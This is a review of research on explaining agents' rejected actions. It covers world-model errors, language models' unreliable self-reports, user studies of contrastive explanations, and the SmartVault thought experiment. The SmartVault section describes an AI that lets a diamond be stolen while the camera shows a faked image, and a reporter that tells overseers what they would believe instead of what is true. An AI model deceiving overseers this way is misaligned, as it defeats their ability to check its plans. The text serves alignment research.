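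Nam and colleagues looked for the same weakness in models trained on recordings of experts. They designed new tasks where each position and each action was familiar on its own but the combinations were rare. The table gives the squared error of a single prediction, as a multiple of the error on the original Push-T task:

| New task | Models that see images | Models given true positions |
|---|---|---|
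| Avoid-T (steer clear of the block) | 0.7–1.6 | 1.2–1.3 |
| Push-T Antigoal (contact with the block) | 1.1–4.8 | 13–52 |
| Stack-T (contact with the block) | 1.4–8.0 | 70–476 |

The largest multiples look worse than they are because those models had made almost no error on the original task. Still, the table shows that even models given the exact position of every object can mispredict unfamiliar pushes. A low average error can also be misleading. On Avoid-T, one image model had a lower error than usual, but the success rate of an agent that planned with it fell from 43% to zero.

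Models can learn to ignore the action. Experts far from the block nearly always move towards it, so a model can predict the next state well without using the action. Nam and colleagues found that swapping in a different action changed the predictions least in regions where experts behave most uniformly. *Counterfactual Action Evaluation, Observation Bottlenecks, and Representation Geometry* (2026) describes a model that responded only weakly to a replaced action even where the simulator showed a visible effect. An agent that relied on such a model would tell the user that the other action would have made little difference. This mistake is dangerous because the user could take it for a real finding.

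In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) test whether a world model ignores actions by shuffling the actions between recordings and measuring how much the model's error rises. They trained a model with 350 million parameters on 200 simulated tasks, then tried it on ten new ones. Shuffling multiplied the error on the new tasks by only 1.12, just above the 1.1 at which they count a model as ignoring actions. The model's rollouts were also worse than repeating the last image. After further training on 50 recordings of human play per task, shuffling multiplied the error by 2.42, and the rollouts were better than repeating the last image.

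They also found three warning signs of a poor prediction that a program can compute without knowing the true outcome. One is how much the results differ when the program generates the same prediction several times with different random numbers. On new recordings of familiar tasks, each sign had a correlation of about 0.8 in absolute value with the quality of the rollout. A designer could display such a warning beside the forecast for a rejected action, so that users know when the forecast may be unreliable.

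Even a perfectly trained transition model predicts only the average result of an action, not the result it would have had on a particular occasion. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) describes a way to correct for this, using a hidden current as an example. The method measures how far the current pushed the real outcome from the predicted one, then shifts the prediction for the heading not taken by the same amount. This works when the disturbance affects both actions alike, but it would not work for the robot, because a wet floor causes a fall in one corridor and has no effect in the other.

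### What language models report about themselves

A language model's report may have little connection to any prediction it made. Most researchers have tested this by checking the report against the model's later behaviour. They ask a model to explain an answer or predict what it would do, then change the question and see whether the model behaves as described.

These tests measure how well a model predicts its own behaviour rather than outcomes in the world, so they are only indirect evidence about reports of counterfactual outcomes. They do show whether a model's account of itself can be trusted at all.

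Work from before 2025 is now mostly of historical interest because the models were much weaker, but it framed the problem. In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) asked whether an explanation lets people predict a model's answers to related questions. In one example, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca, explaining that most people in Morocco don't eat pork. A reader would expect it to answer that pork belly is hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered that it isn't.

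For each explanation, language models wrote up to ten related questions. Three people then judged what answer, if any, the explanation implied. The researchers measured how often that answer matched the model's real one. They did this for yes-or-no questions and for a task where the model picks the better of two replies, with GPT-4 standing in for the human judges on the second task:

| Task | GPT-3.5, explains first | GPT-3.5, answers first | GPT-4, explains first | GPT-4, answers first |
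|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions | 77.3% | 76.8% | 81.1% | 83.9% |
| Picking the better reply | 86.3% | 85.2% | 93.0% | 91.5% |

Writing the reasoning before the answer made no clear difference, which casts doubt on the assumption that such reasoning shows how the model decides. The match also had almost no correlation with how plausible people found an explanation (0.012, compared with 0.388 between different people's plausibility ratings). Training models to give explanations that people like would therefore not be enough to make the explanations more informative.

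The percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how well people would do with no explanation. The models answered 75.9% of the original yes-or-no questions correctly. If the related questions were about as hard, someone who knew the facts and ignored the explanation would have matched the model nearly as often. The explanations did affect the judges, since the match rate fell from 83.4% to 38.2% when the researchers made a model justify the answer it had not chosen. The results leave out about 40% of the generated yes-or-no questions because the explanation implied no answer to them. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) provides the missing comparison by having the same predictor guess the model's answer first without the explanation and then with it.

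In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder and colleagues tested whether a model has information about itself that an outsider can't get by observing its behaviour. They trained one model to predict features of its own answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, and still predicted it well after the researchers deliberately changed it. But it failed on more complex tasks and on tasks unlike those in its training.

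*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that a model might predict itself better than a model trained on different data can because the two differ in many ways, even if it has no special access to its own workings. A fairer comparison is with a nearly identical model. On questions of grammar and word prediction, this comparison gave no evidence of special access.

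Another 2025 study, by Mayne and colleagues, tested explanations closer to those people want from agents. It asked language models to change an input so that their own decision would change. When the models could make any edit, the decision usually changed, but the edits were far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest sufficient edit, the models usually changed too little and their decision stayed the same. The delivery robot switches corridors when the chance of a wet floor drops below 20%. If it answered like these models, it would first say that it would take the short corridor if the floor were never wet, which is true but not very informative. Asked for the smallest change, it would answer 24%, even though it would still go the long way at 24%.

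By 2026, researchers were testing models' self-reports against their internal activity. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) cites several studies from that year. In one, Jack Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a known concept into a model's activity and asked the model whether it detected anything. Models sometimes detected and named the concept, but not reliably. Lederman and Mahowald call such introspection "content-agnostic", which suggests that a model can detect that something has changed without identifying what it is. Other researchers now train models to introspect, including Hahami and colleagues, who use small models in *Introspection fine-tuning*.

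Training can thus improve some self-reports. Binder and colleagues had already found this, and Roy and colleagues found it for agents that had to rely on their own reports. But noticing an inserted concept is very different from reporting the expected outcome of a rejected plan. The researchers in these tests did not compare reported outcomes with the outcomes the model expected, because they had no independent record of those expectations.

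### The diamond on the camera

An accurate report can also leave out a disaster. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this problem with the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI operates to protect a diamond. A learned predictor takes recent camera images and a possible plan, and outputs the video that the camera would show if the AI carried out the plan. People rate these videos, and the AI searches for a plan whose video looks good.

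Many plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge them by the video the AI predicts. One plan might let a thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the camera. The predicted video would accurately show what looks like the diamond. If someone asked why the AI didn't just lock the door, it could show two accurate forecasts, an empty pedestal after the lock fails and an apparent diamond under its chosen plan, and the comparison would make the worse plan look better.

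To predict that video, the predictor must in some form represent the fact that the camera would be showing a picture. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information by asking questions. They add a second output to the predictor's network, called the reporter, and train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. They hope it will then answer truthfully in cases that people can't judge.

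The reporter could learn to do either of two things. A direct translator takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. A human simulator takes the predicted video and works out what a person watching it would believe. Asked whether the diamond is still there, they would answer as follows:

| Case | Camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
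| A thief takes it openly | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes it and clumsily covers the camera | Obvious tampering | No | No |
| A thief takes it and fakes the image perfectly | Diamond | No | Yes |

Only the first three cases can be in the training data, because people would mislabel the fourth. The two reporters give the same answers in all three, so they get the same score and the data doesn't favour the honest one. If people mislabel even a few examples, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

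Christiano and colleagues look for a solution by having one side propose a training method and the other describe a case where it fails. One proposal is to have a person secretly plan the tampering and then label the result. Suppose the camera's software has 100 flaws and this person exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will be fooled, so a reporter that imitates this observer will lose points. But a reporter could get a perfect score by imitating a more thorough observer who checks all 100 flaws. That reporter would still miss an attack that relies on physics no human knows.

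People could instead learn that physics from AI assistants. Christiano and colleagues assume, for the sake of argument, that the assistants are safe and honest. Even then, teaching people everything the predictor knows might take much more computation than training the predictor did, and developers in a hurry would skip it. A third proposal is to search directly for the picture of the world that would let people make the best predictions. That picture might contain nothing that corresponds to a diamond or a thief, in which case nobody could use it to label anything. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data will not be enough on its own. They also tried training rules meant to favour the direct translator when both reporters fit the data, but found these insufficient too.

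### Replies to the problem

The simplest solution is to install more cameras. Christiano and colleagues think this is sensible but unstable, because people would have to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that is supposed to guard it.

The problem also might not arise. The predictor already represents what is going on, and a network may learn to translate that into words more easily than it learns to simulate a person's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues find this plausible but set it aside because they want a method that works in the worst case. They fear that a method that only happens to work will stop working as systems become more capable. A developer preparing to release a particular system could reasonably care more about whether that system's reports are honest, and could stage some tampering to check. Such checks can only cover tampering that the developer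 knows how to stage.

Other researchers propose examining the predictor's internals instead of relying on its reports. Probes can already find winning moves that a chess network abandoned. They work when researchers know which fact to look for and can label examples of it. Christiano and colleagues worry most about predictors whose concepts don't match human ones, which may have no separate representation of a fact like "the camera is showing something false" for a probe to find.

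In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a different kind of predictor, called a Scientist AI, that would have no goals and take no actions. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would answer questions by giving the probability that a statement is true or that an event will happen. They hope that training it to explain what people write and do would avoid the deceptive habits a system can learn by imitating or pleasing people.

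The Scientist AI's explanations would begin as summaries. A person or another AI could then ask it to justify any step, and to justify that justification in turn, much as scientists question one another's results. To rule out a hidden motive, such as forecasting an election result in order to bring it about, users could ask for predictions about a world where the Scientist AI doesn't exist or has no influence. Bengio and colleagues also want to use it as a guardrail that estimates the chance of harm from each action an agent proposes and blocks those that are too risky. It could also estimate the chance of harm from the alternatives.

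Like a simulator, a guardrail of this kind would not show what the agent itself expected unless it also explained the agent's beliefs. Bengio and colleagues intend the Scientist AI to understand and predict agents, including deceptive ones.

Christiano and colleagues had already raised an objection that applies to the further questioning. They considered schemes where AI systems debate or break an argument into steps that people can check, and argued that a system could still know things that no such process would reveal. Each step of a justification might convince people, yet the justification could leave out a fact that people have no term for. Bengio and colleagues expect theories that explain the data well to tend to be interpretable, as scientific theories are. That may be true of theories about thieves and cameras, but a very capable predictor might use much stranger theories.

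They also argue that their training objective has a single best solution, which the system would approach as it gets more computing power. But more computing power can't supply missing data. The theory that the slope adds 1 and the brakes do nothing fits every record from the ramp as well as the theory that the slope adds 2 and the brakes remove 1. The proposal handles this well in principle, because a system that weighs all the theories consistent with the data should report that it doesn't know whether the robot would have gained 5 units of speed or 10. A single learned transition model would give only one of the two numbers. Weighing all the theories is difficult with limited computing power, because the system has to approximate and may never generate the theory that matters.

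Predictions about a world without the predictor suit questions about the past, since nobody's reaction can change what would have happened yesterday. They are less suitable for deciding what to do next, because people have to allow for their own response to the forecast. If the system predicts a fall in the short corridor because the floor is wet, and somebody mops it, the fall won't happen. Bengio and colleagues offer the guardrail because, as they acknowledge, companies are building agents anyway. To be useful in the SmartVault, the guardrail would have to recognise a faked image that people can't, and then report it in words they understand.

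## Whether people understand agents better when shown the alternatives

Even an honest and accurate report helps only if people draw the right conclusions from it. Suppose a supervisor has watched the delivery robot take the long corridor fifty times. They can already predict its next trip, so hearing about the short corridor can't improve that prediction. But they may not know that the robot is avoiding falls, and they can't tell whether it estimates the risk correctly or wrongly expects to fall on half its trips through the short corridor. Hearing what the robot expects to happen there could help with both. Whether a study finds a benefit therefore depends on the task people are given.

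In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) argue that researchers should test explanations by measuring what people can do after seeing them, using tasks with right and wrong answers. They object that the common practice of asking people whether an explanation was clear or satisfying only measures opinions. Participants could instead predict the agent's next action, pick its goal or next sub-goal from a list, or work out what change in the situation would make it act differently. When people work in a team with an agent, researchers can also measure how well the team does and how often its members get in each other's way.

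Each measure has weaknesses. People can sometimes guess the next action, and one action reveals little about a task with thousands of steps. Researchers have to train several agents with different rewards to test whether people can identify a goal. They have not agreed on a definition of a sub-goal. An explanation that describes a changed situation often gives away the answer to a question about changed situations.

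None of these tasks involves predicting how a rejected action would have turned out. The studies below didn't test such predictions either, although several showed people the outcomes of rejected actions. They tested whether seeing the alternatives helped people understand the agent better in other ways.

### What people say they prefer

Van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people pairs of sample explanations from their small grid world and asked which one in each pair better helped them understand the agent's behaviour. The explanations varied in whether they covered a single action or the whole policy, and in whether they listed every consequence or only the differences from the second-best option. Participants then said which properties had guided their choices. They tended to favour explanations that covered the policy and gave plenty of information. Van der Waa and colleagues caution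 that the best next move in such a simple grid was usually obvious, so explaining that move alone may have seemed trivial.

Gyevnar and colleagues compared CEMA's explanations of a self-driving car with explanations written by people. 54 people described and explained the car's behaviour in four animated scenarios. Another 200 people then rated explanations on a five-point scale. For each scenario, they saw ten explanations drawn at random from a set of 5 from CEMA and the 25 best-rated human ones. CEMA's explanations scored about 0.2 points higher on average, but the difference was statistically significant only when the survey didn't highlight which explanations came from CEMA. The study did not test whether people understood the car better afterwards.

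In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Michael Winikoff tested whether people prefer contrastive explanations to full ones. The 104 participants saw three situations involving a robot that makes pancakes and three involving a search-and-rescue drone. One group received a full explanation of each choice, another a contrastive explanation, and a third no explanation. Everyone then compared the full and contrastive explanations for all six situations. They preferred the contrastive one in two situations and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the remaining two.

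One of the contrastive explanations may have failed because it used the wrong foil. It explained why the robot had flipped a pancake with a spatula rather than by throwing it. It left out that the pancake was ready to be flipped, because that would have been a reason to throw it too, so people who wondered why the robot was flipping the pancake at that moment got no answer. Winikoff recommends making sure that the foil matches what users expected, for example by letting them name it.

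### Predicting the agent's next action

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal and colleagues divided 120 people into four groups of 30 and showed them clips of an agent playing StarCraft II. One group saw only the clips. The other three could also ask why the agent did or did not take a particular action. Depending on the group, the answers they received were based on a list of relevant variables, a causal graph, or a more detailed version of that graph. Everyone then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. A correct answer earned 2 points and "I don't know" earned 1, so someone who answered "I don't know" every time would score 8 out of 16.

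| Group | Average score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Clips only | 8.53 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 |
| Detailed causal graph | 10.20 |
| Causal graph | 10.90 |

The group with the simpler causal graph did significantly better than the first two groups. They correctly predicted about 5.5 of the 8 clips, compared with 4.2 for people who saw only the clips. This is good evidence that causal explanations help people predict what an agent will do. It is weaker evidence that showing alternatives helps, because participants could ask both "why?" and "why not?", and only the answers to "why not?" mentioned an alternative. People who asked more questions also didn't tend to score higher.

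Alabdulkarim and colleagues tested 81 people on a simpler task. An agent had to cross a room to a green square, and participants predicted whether it would go up or down. Some coloured objects in the room were dangerous, but participants didn't know which. In the first of three rounds, the researchers chose the dangerous objects only after each person had answered, so that everyone was wrong and had something to learn. The dangerous objects stayed the same for the other two rounds.

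After each round, one group read an explanation based on the influence predictors. One such explanation was that going down would take the agent through regions influenced by the dangerous blue obstacles and that going up "feels safer". A second group saw the average Q-value along each path, such as 9.84 for up and 9.66 for down. A third saw a heatmap of the agent's values across the room, and the last group saw only the correct answer.

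| Explanation | Second round correct | Third round correct | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence-based | 90% | 95% | 86% |
| Q-values | 81% | 81% | 67% |
| Heatmap | 79% | 79% | 63% |
| None | 75% | 70% | 55% |

With about 20 people in each group, the only significant difference was between the influence-based explanations and no explanation. Both the influence-based and the Q-value explanations compared the agent's path with the rejected one, so the comparison alone probably doesn't account for the better result. The influence-based explanations also named the dangerous objects, which was almost all that people needed for the next round. When participants gave reasons for their predictions, 71% of those shown influence-based explanations used the kinds of information the explanation had given them, compared with 28% for Q-values and 21% for heatmaps. People shown Q-values or heatmaps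 still relied heavily on the agent's earlier behaviour.

In a longer laboratory study, Anderson and colleagues recruited 124 students, none of whom had studied AI, for sessions of up to two hours. At each of 14 decision points in a simple strategy game, participants predicted which object the agent would attack, then saw what it did. One group saw reward bars, which showed the separate values the agent expected from each available action. A second group saw saliency maps, which highlighted the parts of the game that most affected the agent's estimates. A third group saw both, and a fourth saw neither. The accuracy of the predictions varied markedly between decision points, and no group clearly improved as the session went on.

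### When a contrast adds work

*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez, 2022) provides the strongest evidence against contrastive explanations. The researchers created policies for moving around a maze and explained each one with a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no questions that leads to an action. A complete tree showed the agent's action for every position. For the contrastive trees, participants had to memorise the rule followed by another player, "Alice", who went up in one half of the maze and down in the other, and stayed put if blocked. A contrastive tree showed the agent's action only where it differed from Alice's, and showed "same as Alice" everywhere else.

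Participants used the trees to predict the agent's action at a marked position. The researchers recruited 87 people online and analysed the results of the 51 who passed the practice questions within two tries. Each person answered four questions with complete trees and four with contrastive ones. Small trees had 4 or 5 endpoints and large ones had 9 or 10. The instructions put accuracy before speed. Because accuracy was high, the researchers mainly compared how long people took and how difficult they found each question.

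| Complete tree | Contrastive tree | Time taken | Perceived difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Small | No significant difference | Complete easier |
| Small | Large | Complete faster | Complete easier |
| Large | Large | Complete faster | No significant difference |
| Large | Small | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Accuracy ranged from 72% to 92% and never differed significantly between the two types of tree, even when the contrastive trees were about half the size of the others.

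Narayanan and colleagues suggest that people may have needed extra effort to keep Alice's rule in mind, though they say other factors could be responsible. When tested halfway through, 98% of participants remembered the rule correctly. But anyone who reached "same as Alice" still had to apply the rule to find the answer, which a complete tree showed directly.

Miller's case for contrastive explanation assumes that the listener already has a foil in mind and wants to know only how it differs. Here the participants had to learn the foil first, which removed much of that advantage. The trees also described only what the agent would do, without its reasons or the outcomes of either policy. The result is a serious objection to describing a policy by its differences from another one, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people benefit from seeing what would have happened after a rejected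 action.

Tree size may also matter more than the experiment could show, because Narayanan and colleagues kept the trees small enough to fit on a screen. They think much larger complete trees would probably be very hard to understand, which could make contrastive ones the better choice. Winikoff found in a computer test that once full explanations had more than about ten parts, contrastive ones stayed roughly the same length while the full ones kept growing.

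### Working out what the agent wants

Amitai and colleagues trained three driving agents with different rewards for changing lanes, driving fast and staying in the right-hand lane. Participants saw four moments from each agent's drives and then said which of two things the agent cared about more, such as speed or changing lanes. In the first study, each of 115 people saw only one type of explanation. In the second, 49 people saw three types, one for each agent. The scores are the average share of correct answers:

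| What people saw | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Clips of the agent's driving | 0.31 | Not tested |
| Clips with the alternative (COViz) | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Reward bars | 0.45 | 0.48 |
| COViz and reward bars together | 0.64 | 0.63 |

The combination did significantly better than everything else in both studies. It helped most with an agent whose two strongest preferences tended to go together on the road, which made them hard to tell apart just by watching it drive.

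These studies provide the best evidence that alternatives help. When people saw only reward bars for the chosen action, the score was 0.45. It rose to 0.64 with the combined explanation, which added the rejected action's bars and a video of where that action would have led. The design doesn't show whether the gain came from the simulated outcome, the agent's expectations about the rejected action, or the chance to compare them.

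Adding only the simulated outcome to ordinary clips raised the score less, from 0.31 to 0.42. Amitai and colleagues say that COViz and reward bars each did better than guessing, even when used alone. That is hard to reconcile with these scores, because guessing would score 0.5 if each question had only two possible answers, as their example does.

The choice of moments also mattered. In another experiment, Amitai and colleagues showed moments the agent often encountered instead of those where the alternative made the most difference. With these uninformative moments, participants who saw only COViz or only reward bars did worse than chance, and only those who saw both did better than chance.

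*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) asked 100 people to identify the goals of agents playing Ms. Pacman. Each of the four agents was trained for a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as quickly as possible. Participants saw a moment from the game with an explanation of one agent's decision, then picked that agent's goal from the four. They answered four questions with each of four types of explanation and rated their confidence each time. Guessing would give 25% correct answers.

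| Explanation | Correct | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation | 53.0% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards for the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 37% | 3.01 |
| Next action in words | 28.7% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 24% | 3.23 |

The two explanations that looked ahead did better than the two about the next action. However, the chart of expected rewards worked well for only one goal, losing a life. The agent with that goal was the only one with negative rewards, and people identified it 50.5% of the time just by noticing the minus signs. For the other three goals, they did little better than guessing.

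None of these explanations showed a rejected action, yet a plain video of the agent's behaviour did best, whereas plain clips did worst in Amitai and colleagues' first study. The two results are compatible because Towers and colleagues chose goals that would make the agents behave visibly differently. Amitai and colleagues' agents all valued the same three things and differed only in how much they valued each, so a lane change could fit several sets of preferences. Showing alternatives is probably most useful when the agent's ordinary behaviour fits more than one explanation, as the delivery robot's does.

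### Spotting a fault and making a decision

For safety researchers, the most relevant test is whether people notice a fault in an agent that appears to work. Anderson and colleagues' study offers some evidence, because their agent had a hidden fault. Random exploration during training had led it to expect large penalties for damaging friendly units, even from many actions that attacked only enemies. Its play still looked sensible because it never attacked a friendly unit when it had another option.

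At the end of the session, participants described in writing how the agent made its decisions. Eight of the 124 mentioned this fault, and all eight had seen reward bars. About half the participants had seen the bars, so only around one in eight of those who saw them reported the fault. One wrote that the agent seemed afraid that a future map might contain only friendly forts, which it would then have to damage. More participants might have found the fault if the researchers had asked them to look for one.

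Anderson and colleagues also scored the descriptions for accuracy. People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps scored significantly higher than people who saw neither. Across all four groups, reward bars significantly improved scores, while the benefit of saliency maps was less certain. The maps did seem to help people notice that the agent behaved differently when it was close to dying, since 10 of the 15 people who noticed this had seen them. People can therefore learn different things about the same agent from different explanations, and a test of only one kind of understanding may not detect this.

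There is less evidence on whether alternatives help people make decisions. According to Narayanan and colleagues, Amitai and Amir found that people picked the better of two agents more often when they saw videos of where the agents disagreed than when they saw a separate summary of each. A manager choosing between two robots faces a similar decision. The result may differ from the maze study's because the tasks differ. People have to compare two agents to choose between them, and a contrastive explanation gives them part of that comparison, which they don't need when predicting one agent's action.

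In a driving study by Omeiza and colleagues that Winikoff describes, contrastive explanations also helped with one task and not another. People who received them didn't understand the vehicle significantly better than people who received ordinary "why" explanations, but they were significantly better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. To decide whether a driver was at fault, people have to consider what else the driver could have done, and contrastive explanations include that information.

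### Liking an explanation and learning from it

In several of these studies, people couldn't tell which explanations helped them, so asking them can't replace testing them. In Amitai and colleagues' second study, 57% of participants ranked COViz first, although it had the lowest score. The combination of COViz and reward bars had the highest score, but 53% ranked it last, and one participant found it "too confusing". In the first study, people who saw only clips of the agent's driving gave the highest average satisfaction rating and got the fewest answers right, though the differences in satisfaction were not significant.

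Towers and colleagues found much the same. People rated their understanding almost equally for the video and the description of the next action, yet they identified the goal nearly twice as often with the video. The chart of expected rewards was rated lowest for understanding and ease of use but led to the second-highest score. Towers and colleagues conclude that such ratings show which explanation people prefer but can be misleading about which one works. They add that in two earlier studies of agents' goals and priorities, people also performed poorly while being highly confident.

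The explanations people rate highest are sometimes also the ones that help them predict best. In Alabdulkarim and colleagues' study, influence-based explanations led to the best predictions and received the highest ratings for everything except trust. Of the people who described their explanation as useful, 89% got both predictions right. In Madumal and colleagues' study, people given causal explanations predicted the agent best and rated their explanations as more complete and satisfying than did people given lists of relevant variables. However, they didn't rate their explanations significantly higher for helping them understand the agent, even though their predictions showed that they understood it better.

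Feedback may explain the difference. Alabdulkarim and colleagues' participants learned after each round whether they had been right, which gave them some way to judge how useful the explanation was. A person supervising a real agent often gets no such feedback, because nobody finds out how the rejected action would have turned out.

### Trusting an explanation too much

A persuasive explanation can do harm if it makes people trust an agent that is wrong. None of these studies tested this directly by giving people a convincing but false explanation and measuring whether they acted on it, but they do provide evidence about confidence and trust.

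In Towers and colleagues' study, people were confident or very confident in 859 of their 1,600 answers, but only 38% of those were correct. For the video, accuracy generally rose with confidence, except for a handful of very unconfident answers. For the description of the next action, people who were very confident were correct 21% of the time, which is worse than chance.

The saliency maps were especially misleading. For all four goals, people's most common answer was wrong. When the agent was trying to lose a life, for example, the most common answer was that it was trying to eat dots. Towers and colleagues suspect that people assumed the network focused on the same things that a human player with that goal would. If so, an accurate explanation can still mislead people.

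Gyevnar and colleagues measured trust in self-driving cars before half the participants rated explanations and after the other half did. Trust was slightly but significantly higher in the second group. People who rated CEMA's explanations higher also reported more trust. But the survey didn't include a car that drove badly, so it can't show whether the explanations would also have raised trust in such a car. Madumal and colleagues found no significant effect on trust and remark that their agent may not have been a trustworthy StarCraft player, in which case their participants reacted sensibly.

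Explanations can also lower people's trust in a system that deserves it. Winikoff's robot and drone both worked as intended, but in two of the six situations, people who read full explanations were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people who read no explanation. Contrastive explanations did not have this effect. People who read them trusted the system about half a point more on a five-point scale than people who read full explanations, but not significantly more than people who read no explanation.

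Winikoff speculates that people lose confidence when an explanation is too long or complicated. He also cites a study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's recommendations, possibly because the explanations told them things they already knew.

A good explanation should therefore raise a supervisor's trust in the delivery robot whose predictions match the true odds and lower it in the one that wrongly predicts it will fall on half its trips, rather than raise trust in both. Testing this requires showing people both robots, but none of the studies that measured trust compared a sound agent with a faulty one.

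### How far these results reach

Most participants were online workers who spent 10 to 40 minutes on a study, and the agents played games, crossed grids or drove simulated cars. Narayanan and colleagues also excluded 36 of their 87 participants for failing the practice questions, so their results apply mainly to people who are comfortable reading decision trees. Engineers who work with an agent for months could learn to use explanations that confused participants in these studies, such as charts of expected rewards, and might care about details that a newcomer would ignore.

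The groups were often small, and the researchers made many comparisons between them. Winikoff tested nine hypotheses, several of them separately for each of six situations, so one or two of the significant results could be due to chance. A result that appears twice, such as the advantage of combining COViz with reward bars, is more reliable.

Researchers have tested some of the four approaches on people much more than others. Simulations, reward bars and causal explanations have each had at least one study in which participants answered questions about the agent. There is less evidence for language models. Zhang and colleagues ran user studies, but the main tests of AXIS and *TalkToAgent* involved no human participants. This gap matters because fluent text is the kind of explanation people are most likely to see, and the studies above show that people can't be relied on to notice when an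 explanation hasn't helped them.

The researchers also chose nearly all the alternatives. COViz showed the agent's second-best action, Winikoff picked the alternatives for the robot and the drone, Narayanan and colleagues had people memorise Alice's rule, and the agent in Alabdulkarim and colleagues' study had only one other option. Only Madumal and colleagues let participants choose which action to ask about, and their agent had just four actions. The spatula example shows how an explanation can fail when it doesn't address the alternative the user has in mind.
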